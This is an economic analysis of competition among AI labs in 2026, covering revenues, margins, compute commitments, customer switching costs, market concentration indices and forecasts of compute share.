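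The example also assumes that firms leave when they can't make money. Google can fund its models from advertising. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it makes its money elsewhere, and a government might support a national lab at a loss for decades. Labs with this kind of support could prevent a monopoly even when ordinary companies could not.

Three or four labs of equal size would still count as a highly concentrated market under the US guidelines. The market would need six to fall below that threshold. In the example, four firms charge 36 for something that costs 20 to supply, so customers pay much more than they would under Bertrand competition.

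Whether the Cournot or the Bertrand model fits AI better probably depends on how much spare compute labs have. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first commit to a capacity and then compete on price can end up with the Cournot result. Amodei's account, in which labs order compute before they know what demand will be, fits this setup well. A lab with no spare computers gains little from undercutting its rivals, since it couldn't serve the customers it won. But a lab with many idle computers would be better off selling their output at almost any price, which is how Bertrand price wars start.

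### Costs, margins and prices in 2026

The labs' accounts give some support to Amodei's story about losses. According to audited figures that reached the press and are summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. One would expect such a loss from a company paying for much larger models than the ones it was selling.

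Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) attributes the improvement to what the company calls compute efficiency, which is its revenue divided by its spending on compute. This ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to the investor research firm Sacra. Anthropic is still above the ratio of 1.5 for Amodei's stylized lab, which he described as profitable with $150 billion of revenue on $100 billion of compute.

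Real labs have other costs, however, including salaries. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, partly because of the expensive short-term compute and partly because of a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted figure overstates Anthropic's profitability, because shares given to employees are a cost to the owners. Still, a company in a pure price war would have trouble earning even a 15% margin. The compute figures also combine training with inference, so they don't show how much Anthropic earns on each answer.

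Prices are still falling, but competition has reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly so far. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is roughly 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI is competing harder on price, and it halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

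A given level of ability has become much cheaper since 2023, but customers will still pay a high price for the best model available. Labs charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens written by GPT-4o, then its leading model. In autumn 2026, according to Sacra's list, Anthropic charged the same for its cheaper Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Part of the difference may reflect a higher cost of running Fable, but these prices are hard to reconcile with the idea that all models are interchangeable.

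The evidence from 2026 looks more like Amodei's small group of profitable firms than a monopoly or a pure price war, though this could change if the labs have bought too much compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand in October. Reaching the frontier therefore used up little of its investors' money, because customers paid for much of the rest.

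Staying at the frontier will cost far more. By November Anthropic had agreed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it expects to incur about half the cost before 2031. Yicai reports that about $214 billion of this total has termination rights or depends on conditions, such as the supplier raising money to build. Most of the rest is harder to cancel. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount.

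These contracts turn much of the cost of inference into a fixed cost. Once a lab has promised to pay for a data center, serving another customer costs little extra until the data center is full. In an interview quoted by R&D World, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said AI has "a really big upfront cost to train the models and to serve inference". A new lab may therefore have to raise money for years of computing capacity as well as for a training run.

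The commitments are dangerous for the incumbents too. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, while Sacra puts its contracted revenue at $13.8 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most customers can leave at any time. If several labs have overestimated demand, they will all be paying for idle data centers and have strong reasons to cut prices. The labs most likely to survive would be those with the largest reserves or a parent company able to cover their losses, even if their models were no better.

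## How far businesses depend on AI labs and whether they can switch

Most of Anthropic's customers are free to leave, but how likely they are to leave depends on how much of their work uses its models and how hard that work would be to move.

### How much work runs through the models

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because they are based on different measures. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Benaich notes in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that 36% of respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses, tracks payments instead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product in October.

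Many of those businesses pay very little. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee that month, less than the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription. In the top 1% of firms by AI spending, the median was $10,200. That 1% is mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and provides 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June.

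Total spending is still large. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. At that rate, the American private sector would spend roughly $280 billion. Azeem Azhar, interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The $280 billion figure is based on firms' plans and probably includes much more than payments for models.

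People also still seem to direct most of the work. Businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, as does their card spending. Stevens (2026) argues in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that AI use would not fall this way if agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working around the clock. A company whose staff still supervise the work can probably carry on without the model, though more slowly.

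Software teams at some companies probably already depend on the leading models enough that their work would get much worse without them. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each bring Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue. For the median business, losing access would still be more of a nuisance than a serious problem.

### Electricity, cloud computing and card payments

Even if every business came to need AI models, that would not determine how many companies supplied them or who profited. Older kinds of infrastructure vary widely in both respects.

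| Industry | Suppliers | Who sets the price | Who captures the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Usually one owner of the local wires, often many power plants | Regulators for the wires, auctions for much of the power | Mostly the users |
| Cloud computing | Three large firms and many small ones | The firms, with discounts for big customers | Shared between users and the large firms |
| Card payments | Two very large networks and a few smaller ones | The networks, within legal limits in some countries | Networks and banks take a large share |

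Businesses need electricity more than they need cloud computing or card networks, yet the company that owns the wires usually earns only a modest return. It has a local monopoly, so a regulator decides what it can charge. Amazon's cloud division has serious competitors, but no regulator sets its prices, and it keeps more than a third of its revenue as operating profit. Visa keeps about half of its revenue as profit after tax.

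Visa can do this even though nearly every shop that takes its cards also takes Mastercard. Using several competing suppliers at once is called *multi-homing*, and it normally gives a buyer bargaining power. It gives a shop much less, because a shop that stops taking Visa may lose the sale when a customer is carrying only a Visa card.

A business that buys from two AI labs is usually in a better position, since it can send the same programming task to either one. In this respect, AI models are more like cloud computing than card payments. The labs also pay much of their revenue to their own suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute.

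### The argument that models will become a commodity

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that AI models are becoming a commodity, a product that buyers consider the same whoever makes it, so its price stays close to the cost of production. The main training data comes from the public internet, so no lab owns it, and anyone can read about the techniques that made training cheaper. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025 that matched OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, with a reported training cost of under $6 million. He also notes that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. He expects that once good models are free to download, the profits will go to companies that build applications on them, and running the models will become a kind of utility.

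DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, which weakens the cost comparison. A better test of the whole argument is whether AI labs can still charge customers much more than it costs to serve them.

Anthropic can charge its customers far more than it spends on serving them. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, according to Kahn. That left about 85% of revenue to cover research, salaries and everything else. Revenue had risen fourteenfold in a year while the cost of serving customers had less than tripled, so the share left over a year earlier must have been only about 12%. Competition would have forced a commodity seller to pass most of that gain on to its customers.

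Customers also don't treat models as interchangeable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Open-weight models there cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but their share of use peaked at 45% in August 2025 and had fallen back to 25% by December. Benchmarks may miss differences that customers care about, or customers may worry about privacy and support.

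Even identical models did not sell like a commodity. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at quite different prices. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on the same day, a 1% lower price was associated with only about 1.1% more use. In a pure commodity market, the cheapest host would take nearly all the business until it ran out of capacity. Differences in speed and reliability probably explain part of why this didn't happen.

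The prices of closed models rarely change, which makes it harder to measure how customers respond to them. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) had to group models together to get around this problem.

Grogan is right about models at older levels of ability. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But customers keep moving to better models. In October 2026, the most advanced ones, such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Astra, accounted for 69.5% of AI spending in Ramp's data, slightly more than the month before.

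The high margins might not last. Kharazian reports that the average price per token fell 21% in a single month, and that spending on tokens grew only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. If these trends continue, the argument that AI models are a commodity will be much stronger in a year.

### What makes it hard to leave

A customer's *switching cost* is what it would lose in money, time and know-how by moving to another supplier. Volume contracts are the most visible part. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, but the company has been offering cheaper tokens to those that commit to a minimum amount over several years. Kahn puts the revenue still to come under these commitments at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, or only four months of sales at the pace of the first half of the year.

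Unlike Google's old search contracts, a minimum commitment lets the customer buy elsewhere, but it can still discourage switching. If a company has promised to spend $10 million with one lab and has used only $6 million, the next $4 million of work there costs it nothing extra. A competitor would have to offer something much better to win that work. The lab also can't raise the agreed price until the contract expires.

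Bundling AI with office software mostly helps Google and Microsoft. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products in connection with those companies' assistants. A company that already pays for Word, Outlook and Teams may decide that the built-in assistant is good enough. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) reports that only 4.5% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Google for AI in January. Ramp counts payments for AI products, so this figure probably misses many companies that get Gemini as part of an office subscription. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite of comparable reach, so bundling is more likely to limit their dominance than to create it.

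Businesses can usually switch labs without moving their company data, because they keep their documents and customer records in their own systems and send the model only what it needs. An assistant's memory of past conversations stays with the lab, but much of it is ordinary text that a user can copy into another assistant. Fine-tuning is harder to move. The customer keeps its training examples but has to pay to train the next model on them and check that the result works.

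Switching the model behind an agent involves a different kind of work. An agent that handles refunds needs access to the order database, permission to issue payments, and limits on how much it can spend without approval. Labs increasingly support the same technical standards for such connections, so a company can often reuse its existing ones. But the new model might misread an instruction that the old one understood, or issue refunds too readily, so the company's security staff will probably want to test it from the beginning.

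Know-how may be the hardest thing to replace when a business switches labs. Employees learn which instructions a model follows badly and where it tends to make mistakes, and they adjust their product accordingly. A business can rely less on this know-how by building its own tests. Lightsource's *Rent the model, own the evals*, written by the head of a company that builds on several labs' models, reports that switching takes the company "days, not quarters" because it keeps the tests and surrounding software itself. This is one company's account of its own product, and many businesses have no such tests.

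### A two-period model of openness and lock-in

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how a lab might exploit this know-how. In the first period, a lab sells access to its AI model to a customer that builds an application on it. The lab chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much documentation, tooling and technical detail it publishes. In the second period, a competitor offers an equally capable AI model at the low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

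Openness makes the lab's model easier to adapt, so the customer builds a better application and uses the model more. But some of what the lab publishes also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. Experience with the lab's model discourages switching, because it lowers the cost of staying and doesn't help the customer use the competitor's model.

Let η be the lab's openness in the first period, Q the amount the customer uses its model then, and *k* the strength of learning from each unit of use. In the second period, the customer's cost of building an application of a given quality is proportional to

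$$\frac{1}{1+kQ} \ \text{ if it stays,} \qquad \frac{1}{1+\eta} \ \text{ if it switches.}$$

Everything else is equal by then, since both suppliers charge the low fee and are as open as possible. The customer therefore stays if its experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the competitor (*kQ* ≥ η).

This leaves the lab three sensible strategies. Under *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, is fully open and accepts that the customer will leave. Under *Defend*, it charges the high fee but publishes little enough that the customer stays. Under *Dominate*, it charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model more and gains more experience. The lab can then be more open without losing the customer.

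The table shows the lab's total profit over both periods, using one of the sets of example values Xu and colleagues give for their model. The high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, the customer earns 5 per unit of use before paying the fee, and openness can go up to 1.5.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 |
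| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** |

When learning is weak, the lab does best to charge the customer and let it leave. When learning is at 0.20, the lab does better to keep the customer, so it cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.33. At 0.25, it lowers its fee and raises openness to 1.29. A lab that becomes cheaper and more open may therefore be trying to lock its customers in.

Forcing the lab to be fully open can backfire in this last case. The lab can no longer keep the customer even at the low fee, so it switches to Harvest and charges the high fee. Openness rises from 1.29 to 1.5, but the higher fee cuts the customer's first-period use from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" if the loss outweighs what the customer and its users later gain from an easier switch. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience also helps it with other models, as Lightsource's tests do.

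"Dominate" is a slightly misleading name because it describes a lab's relationship with one customer. In the range Xu and colleagues study, learning is never strong enough for the lab to keep the customer at the high fee in the second period. The customer is locked in but pays the same as it would elsewhere, which is much milder than monopoly power. The model assumes the customer does not plan ahead when deciding how much to build. A large company that knew it might want to leave would probably try to keep its know-how portable. Nobody seems to have measured *k* for real businesses, so it is unclear which of the three cases is most common.

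### How often customers switch

Demirer and colleagues studied daily records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%, but most of the firms using several models still sent more than 90% of their work to one of them. The researchers conclude that most were trying out alternatives rather than using different models for different jobs.

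These figures are weak evidence of whether firms can leave a lab. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. A firm that used two of them therefore counted as multi-homing, while a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and bought Anthropic's model, Claude, elsewhere did not.

In Ramp's data for October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% paid both, or about half of the businesses that paid for AI. These businesses already have an account and some experience with a second supplier, although some may do all their programming with one lab and keep only a few chatbot subscriptions with the other.

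The lab with the most business customers has also changed quickly. Ramp found 35.9% of businesses paying OpenAI in January 2026 and 19.5% paying Anthropic. By April, Anthropic led 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). OpenAI then recovered and had more customers in October than in January, so many businesses seem to have added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI.

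Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February. OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is, since it exists to let developers change models and its users include many startups.

Some of the turnover is between models from the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of Google's and OpenAI's models hardly changed. Customers were changing models but staying with Anthropic, so a count of model changes would overstate how often they switched labs.

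Large customers can also reduce their dependence on a lab without leaving it. Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon was redesigning its Alexa+ assistant to use Claude less often by sending more requests to Amazon's own models and reusing stored answers. A lab that raised its prices could lose much of its revenue this way while keeping nearly all its customers.

### When a lab cuts off a customer

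A lab can withdraw its model from a business at short notice. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive. Windsurf made a popular programming tool, and news outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was also short of compute.

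Windsurf looked for Claude capacity from other hosts, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access to Claude.

Anthropic could therefore seriously harm a customer at very short notice, though Windsurf had enough alternatives to stay in business. Unlike most customers, Windsurf also competed with Anthropic, which sells its own programming tool. *AI Neutrality* (2026) argues that this conflict of interest is built into the business, because a lab supplies its model to other companies' applications while selling applications that compete with them. As a lab's own products do more kinds of work, more of its customers will be buying from a competitor, as Windsurf was.

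Labs can also end access for other reasons. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, let it end access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it believes there is misuse. Labs need some power of this kind to stop dangerous uses. But outsiders may find it hard to tell a safety decision from a commercial one, and an explanation does little to help a customer who has no good alternative.

### Personal agents as gateways

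Companies that buy AI usually have staff who can compare suppliers. But a personal agent that shops, books travel and answers messages could give the company that owns it power over businesses that never chose to deal with that company.

All the major AI companies have released personal agents since the middle of 2026. Colville, writing for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, thinks each company wants its agent to replace the dozens of apps and websites that people use now. The company behind a dominant agent could charge shops a commission on every sale, recommend whoever paid it most, and use what it knows about people to set the highest price each would accept. It could also influence what news they saw. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that agents should have to work for their users, or at least that users should know when an agent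 is working for a company. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel sees the agent's choice and may never learn which hotels it passed over.

The best reply is that agents could weaken existing gatekeepers. An agent can check fifty shops regardless of which one bought the top ad on Google or ranks first on Amazon. The agent itself may also be easy to replace, since most of the information it needs is in the user's email, calendar and order history, which another agent could read too. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* adds that AI applications may change how online intermediaries work so much that the EU's gatekeeper rules soon become outdated.

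This reply holds only if the companies that hold the email and run the shops let any agent in, and some have refused. Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argues that Comet puts customers' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute worries that companies will come to succeed by having the right connections with large platforms instead of the best agent. According to Claw Times, Meta blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp in favor of its own, and the Italian competition authority and the European Commission responded with interim measures.

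These cases suggest that a lab without its own phones, messaging service or shop would struggle to become the only gateway. Google, with Android and Gmail, is better placed, and so are Apple and Microsoft if their assistants are good enough.

Competition among agents would protect users more than it would protect shops. If each person relies on a single agent, a shop can reach that person only through it, just as it can reach some customers only through Visa. Each agent could therefore charge shops a high commission, and a shop that refused to pay would lose access to that agent's users. Competition would still push agents to treat their users well, but they might fund this partly with money from the shops, as banks use merchants' fees to fund cardholders' rewards.

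## How the market and its computing power are divided

A lab's power over its customers depends partly on how many other companies sell something similar, and the lab's suppliers may in turn have power over the lab. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration among both labs and their suppliers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

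| Step in the supply chain | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% for the largest | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 |

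High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and TSMC of Taiwan does nearly all of it. Factories that make the most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

Most of these figures are lower bounds, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of suppliers too small for the data to list separately. The packaging figure, for example, is just the square of TSMC's 90% share. One firm also has about 86% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing, so the index for that step is at least about 7,400.

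Some raw materials come almost entirely from one country. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, which gives an index of 9,804. A higher price for gallium would hardly matter to a chip maker. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would raise that cost by less than 1%. But without any gallium, the chip maker couldn't make the chip at all. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

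A lab that took over the entire market for models would still depend on a few suppliers and governments it doesn't control. They could probably stop its growth, but not quickly, because it would keep the chips it already had. Akimitsu points out that antitrust authorities can't do much about these suppliers, because most of them are abroad. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

The index also depends on whether it is calculated for firms or countries. Measured by frontier models released, the index for developers was only about 490 in 2025. It is much higher when the same developers are grouped by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026.

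### Why the usage figure may be too low

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many labs' models, had a concentration index of 1,150 on July 20, 2026. Nearly nine equal firms would produce the same index, which is surprising given that two labs get most of the attention. The figure covers only that one day, and Akimitsu calls it a proxy for the wider market.

A developer who has settled on one lab has little reason to use OpenRouter. Its data also leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and large companies' direct contracts with labs.

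The figure also counts tokens instead of dollars. $50 buys a million output tokens from Anthropic's Fable 5.1, or ten million from a model that costs a tenth as much, so cheap models have a much larger share of tokens than of sales. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July. Several developers make these models, so counting tokens makes the market look more evenly divided than counting dollars would.

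Sales are a better guide to market power, but they are also incomplete, because Google gives away a great deal of AI in its search results and none of that counts as revenue from models.

### The index by revenue

Recent revenue figures are available for Anthropic and OpenAI, but little comparable information is available for the other labs. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was almost $50 billion in September, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

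If nobody else sold AI models, Anthropic would have 61.8% of the market and OpenAI 38.2%, for an index of 5,280. Other sellers do exist, and they bring the index down. Let X be their combined annual revenue in billions of dollars, and assume that each of them is so small that its squared share adds almost nothing:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{81^2 + 50^2}{(131 + X)^2}$$

Even if none of the other labs were large, together they would have to sell about $93 billion, more than Anthropic does, for the index to fall to 1,800. If they sold $50 billion, including $30 billion by Google, the index would be about 3,040.

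Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, however. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of what partners such as Microsoft sell. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026) reports that investors have tried to convert one lab's figure to the other's method and concluded that they don't have enough information.

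We can still estimate how much the difference could matter. Earlier reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue about $20 billion higher (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), so $70 billion is a generous guess at what Anthropic's method would give. In the other direction, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic's partners received $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. The table assumes that they now keep 20%.

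| Method | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) | HHI with no other sellers | Other sales needed to reach 1,800 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 81 | 50 | 5,280 | 93 |
| Both count partners' sales in full | 81 | 70 | 5,027 | 101 |
| Both count only their own share | 65 | 50 | 5,085 | 78 |

The accounting changes the size of Anthropic's lead but has little effect on the index. The index can't fall below 5,000 when two firms hold the whole market, so it depends mostly on how much other firms sell.

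Annualized revenue is also a poor measure of a year's sales. Anthropic calculates it by scaling 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions up to a full year. Its annualized revenue was above $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it took in only about $4.6 billion during the year. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

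Calculating the index from actual revenue gives almost the same result, though. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third, its total for the year will be about $50 billion. OpenAI expects about $35 billion. If they were the only two sellers, the index would be about 5,160.

Measured by revenue, the market for AI models is very likely well above the US threshold. It looks much more like a duopoly than a monopoly because the two leaders are close in size.

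### More labs near the frontier

Sales have become concentrated in two labs, but the quality of the models has become more even. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) is a study of 422 models from 59 organizations on LM Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

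Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. One lab with several good models could cause some of this narrowing, but the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the top one also grew 2.4-fold.

Labs improved most where they were furthest behind. If a lab trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category, such as mathematics, its next models typically gained 4.8 points more there. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one. Raman and colleagues tested for this and concluded that noise in the ratings alone did not explain the pattern.

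The labs still have different strengths. After adjusting for each developer's overall performance, 29 of 104 developer-category combinations stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. A customer who needs one kind of work may therefore have fewer good substitutes than the overall ranking suggests.

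Usage also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers (the number of equal firms that would give the same HHI) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This figure has the same weakness as Akimitsu's, and Raman and colleagues list that weakness among their study's limitations.

Two labs take most of the money even though many others are close behind on the leaderboard. One likely reason is that the leaderboard ranks models by votes on single answers, which don't measure what the biggest customers pay for. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and any mistake ruins the job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish about 37% of its jobs. At 99.5%, it will finish about 61%. A voter comparing two answers would hardly notice the difference between these models, but a software company would. If this is right, many labs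 could replace the leaders for ordinary questions, but not yet for the long jobs that bring in the most money.

### The forecast that two labs will outbid everyone

High revenue also lets a lab buy more compute. In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He made the case in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*.

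His argument starts with what a lab can earn from a megawatt of compute, meaning enough chips to draw a megawatt of power. Renting that much typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt it used to serve customers. About a year earlier, the labs had been losing money on serving customers.

Almost anyone can make some money from rented chips at current rents. A small company can download an open-weight model such as Kimi, run it on those chips and sell the output. If it earns $18 million per megawatt, both it and Anthropic make a profit at a rent of $13 million. At $25 million, the small company has to stop, while Anthropic still has half its revenue left after paying rent. The labs can therefore keep raising their bids until most other users drop out, and spend the profit on training better models, which should earn even more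 per megawatt.

Outbidding works this way only if the supply of compute can't grow fast enough for everyone. Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the shortage would last. He estimated that a chip factory needs about $6 billion of investment for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of AI chips it can make per year, a tiny sum compared with what those chips could earn. Dylan Patel agreed that production would expand, but said suppliers far up the chain react slowly. For example, ASML's machines need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and he expects only about 100 of the machines a year by 2030. ASML is the supplier with the maximum score on Akimitsu's scale, so no competitor can make up the shortfall.

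Anthropic's later results roughly fit his revenue figures. He expected it to have a little over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and said that labs used about 40% of their compute to serve customers. That would be 2 gigawatts, so $81 billion of annualized revenue would come to about $40 million per megawatt serving customers. But the other 60% goes to research and training, which bring in no money directly. Across all 5 gigawatts, revenue is only about $16 million per megawatt, barely more than the rent. Anthropic can therefore outbid almost anyone for another megawatt to serve customers, but it could not pay $40 million for every megawatt it uses.

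### Whether his numbers agree

Dylan Patel said the world would add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He agreed when Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this would bring the world total to over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The three additions come to 150, so reaching that total would require the world to have had more than 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

It probably had less than half of that. In January, the research group Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold so far needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI says a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as the chips alone. Starting from about 20 gigawatts gives a total of 170 gigawatts at the end of 2028.

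His figures for the two labs can be checked in the same way. OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less. He said together they would take about 30% of the new compute in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. For 2028 he mentioned 70% to 80%. The table uses 45% for 2027 and assumes nobody retires old chips.

| Year | New compute worldwide (GW) | Two labs' share of it | Two labs' total at year's end (GW) | World total (GW) | Two labs' share of the total |
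|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 13 | 50 | 26% |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35.5 | 100 | 36% |
| 2028 | 70 | 70–80% | 84.5–91.5 | 170 | 50–54% |

The 2026 row already depends on a generous reading of his statement that each lab would end the year above 5 gigawatts. At exactly 5 gigawatts each, they would have taken only about 20% of the new compute. To take 30%, each would need about 6.5 gigawatts.

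Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if each lab kept tripling its compute every year, the two labs would have over 100 gigawatts combined by the end of 2028. Dylan Patel thought this might be difficult, even if they got 70% to 80% of the compute added that year. By his own figures, they would need 92% of it, or 81% if the world added 80 gigawatts in 2028, which he called the upper limit.

So the two labs would need at least 71% of the gigawatts built in 2028 to hold half of the world's total. But he was forecasting usable computing power, and newer chips do more computing per watt, which helps the labs because a larger share of their chips would be new. If each year's chips did 50% more computing per watt than the previous year's, the labs would need about 59% of the computing power added in 2028 to hold half of the world's total.

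If the labs' share of new compute stayed at about half, they could not reach a majority of the world's compute, however good the new chips were. Their share of the total is an average of their shares of what was built each year, and they had much less than half of the earlier compute. His prediction therefore depends on a large jump in their share of new compute in 2028, the year he was least certain about.

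### What could stop it

The labs could bid up the price of compute until this jump is too expensive. Dylan Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute. If Anthropic earns $50 million from a megawatt, it has $37 million left for training and other costs when the megawatt costs $13 million, but only $10 million when it costs $40 million. Compute under older contracts would still be cheap, but each new megawatt would leave less money to buy the next one.

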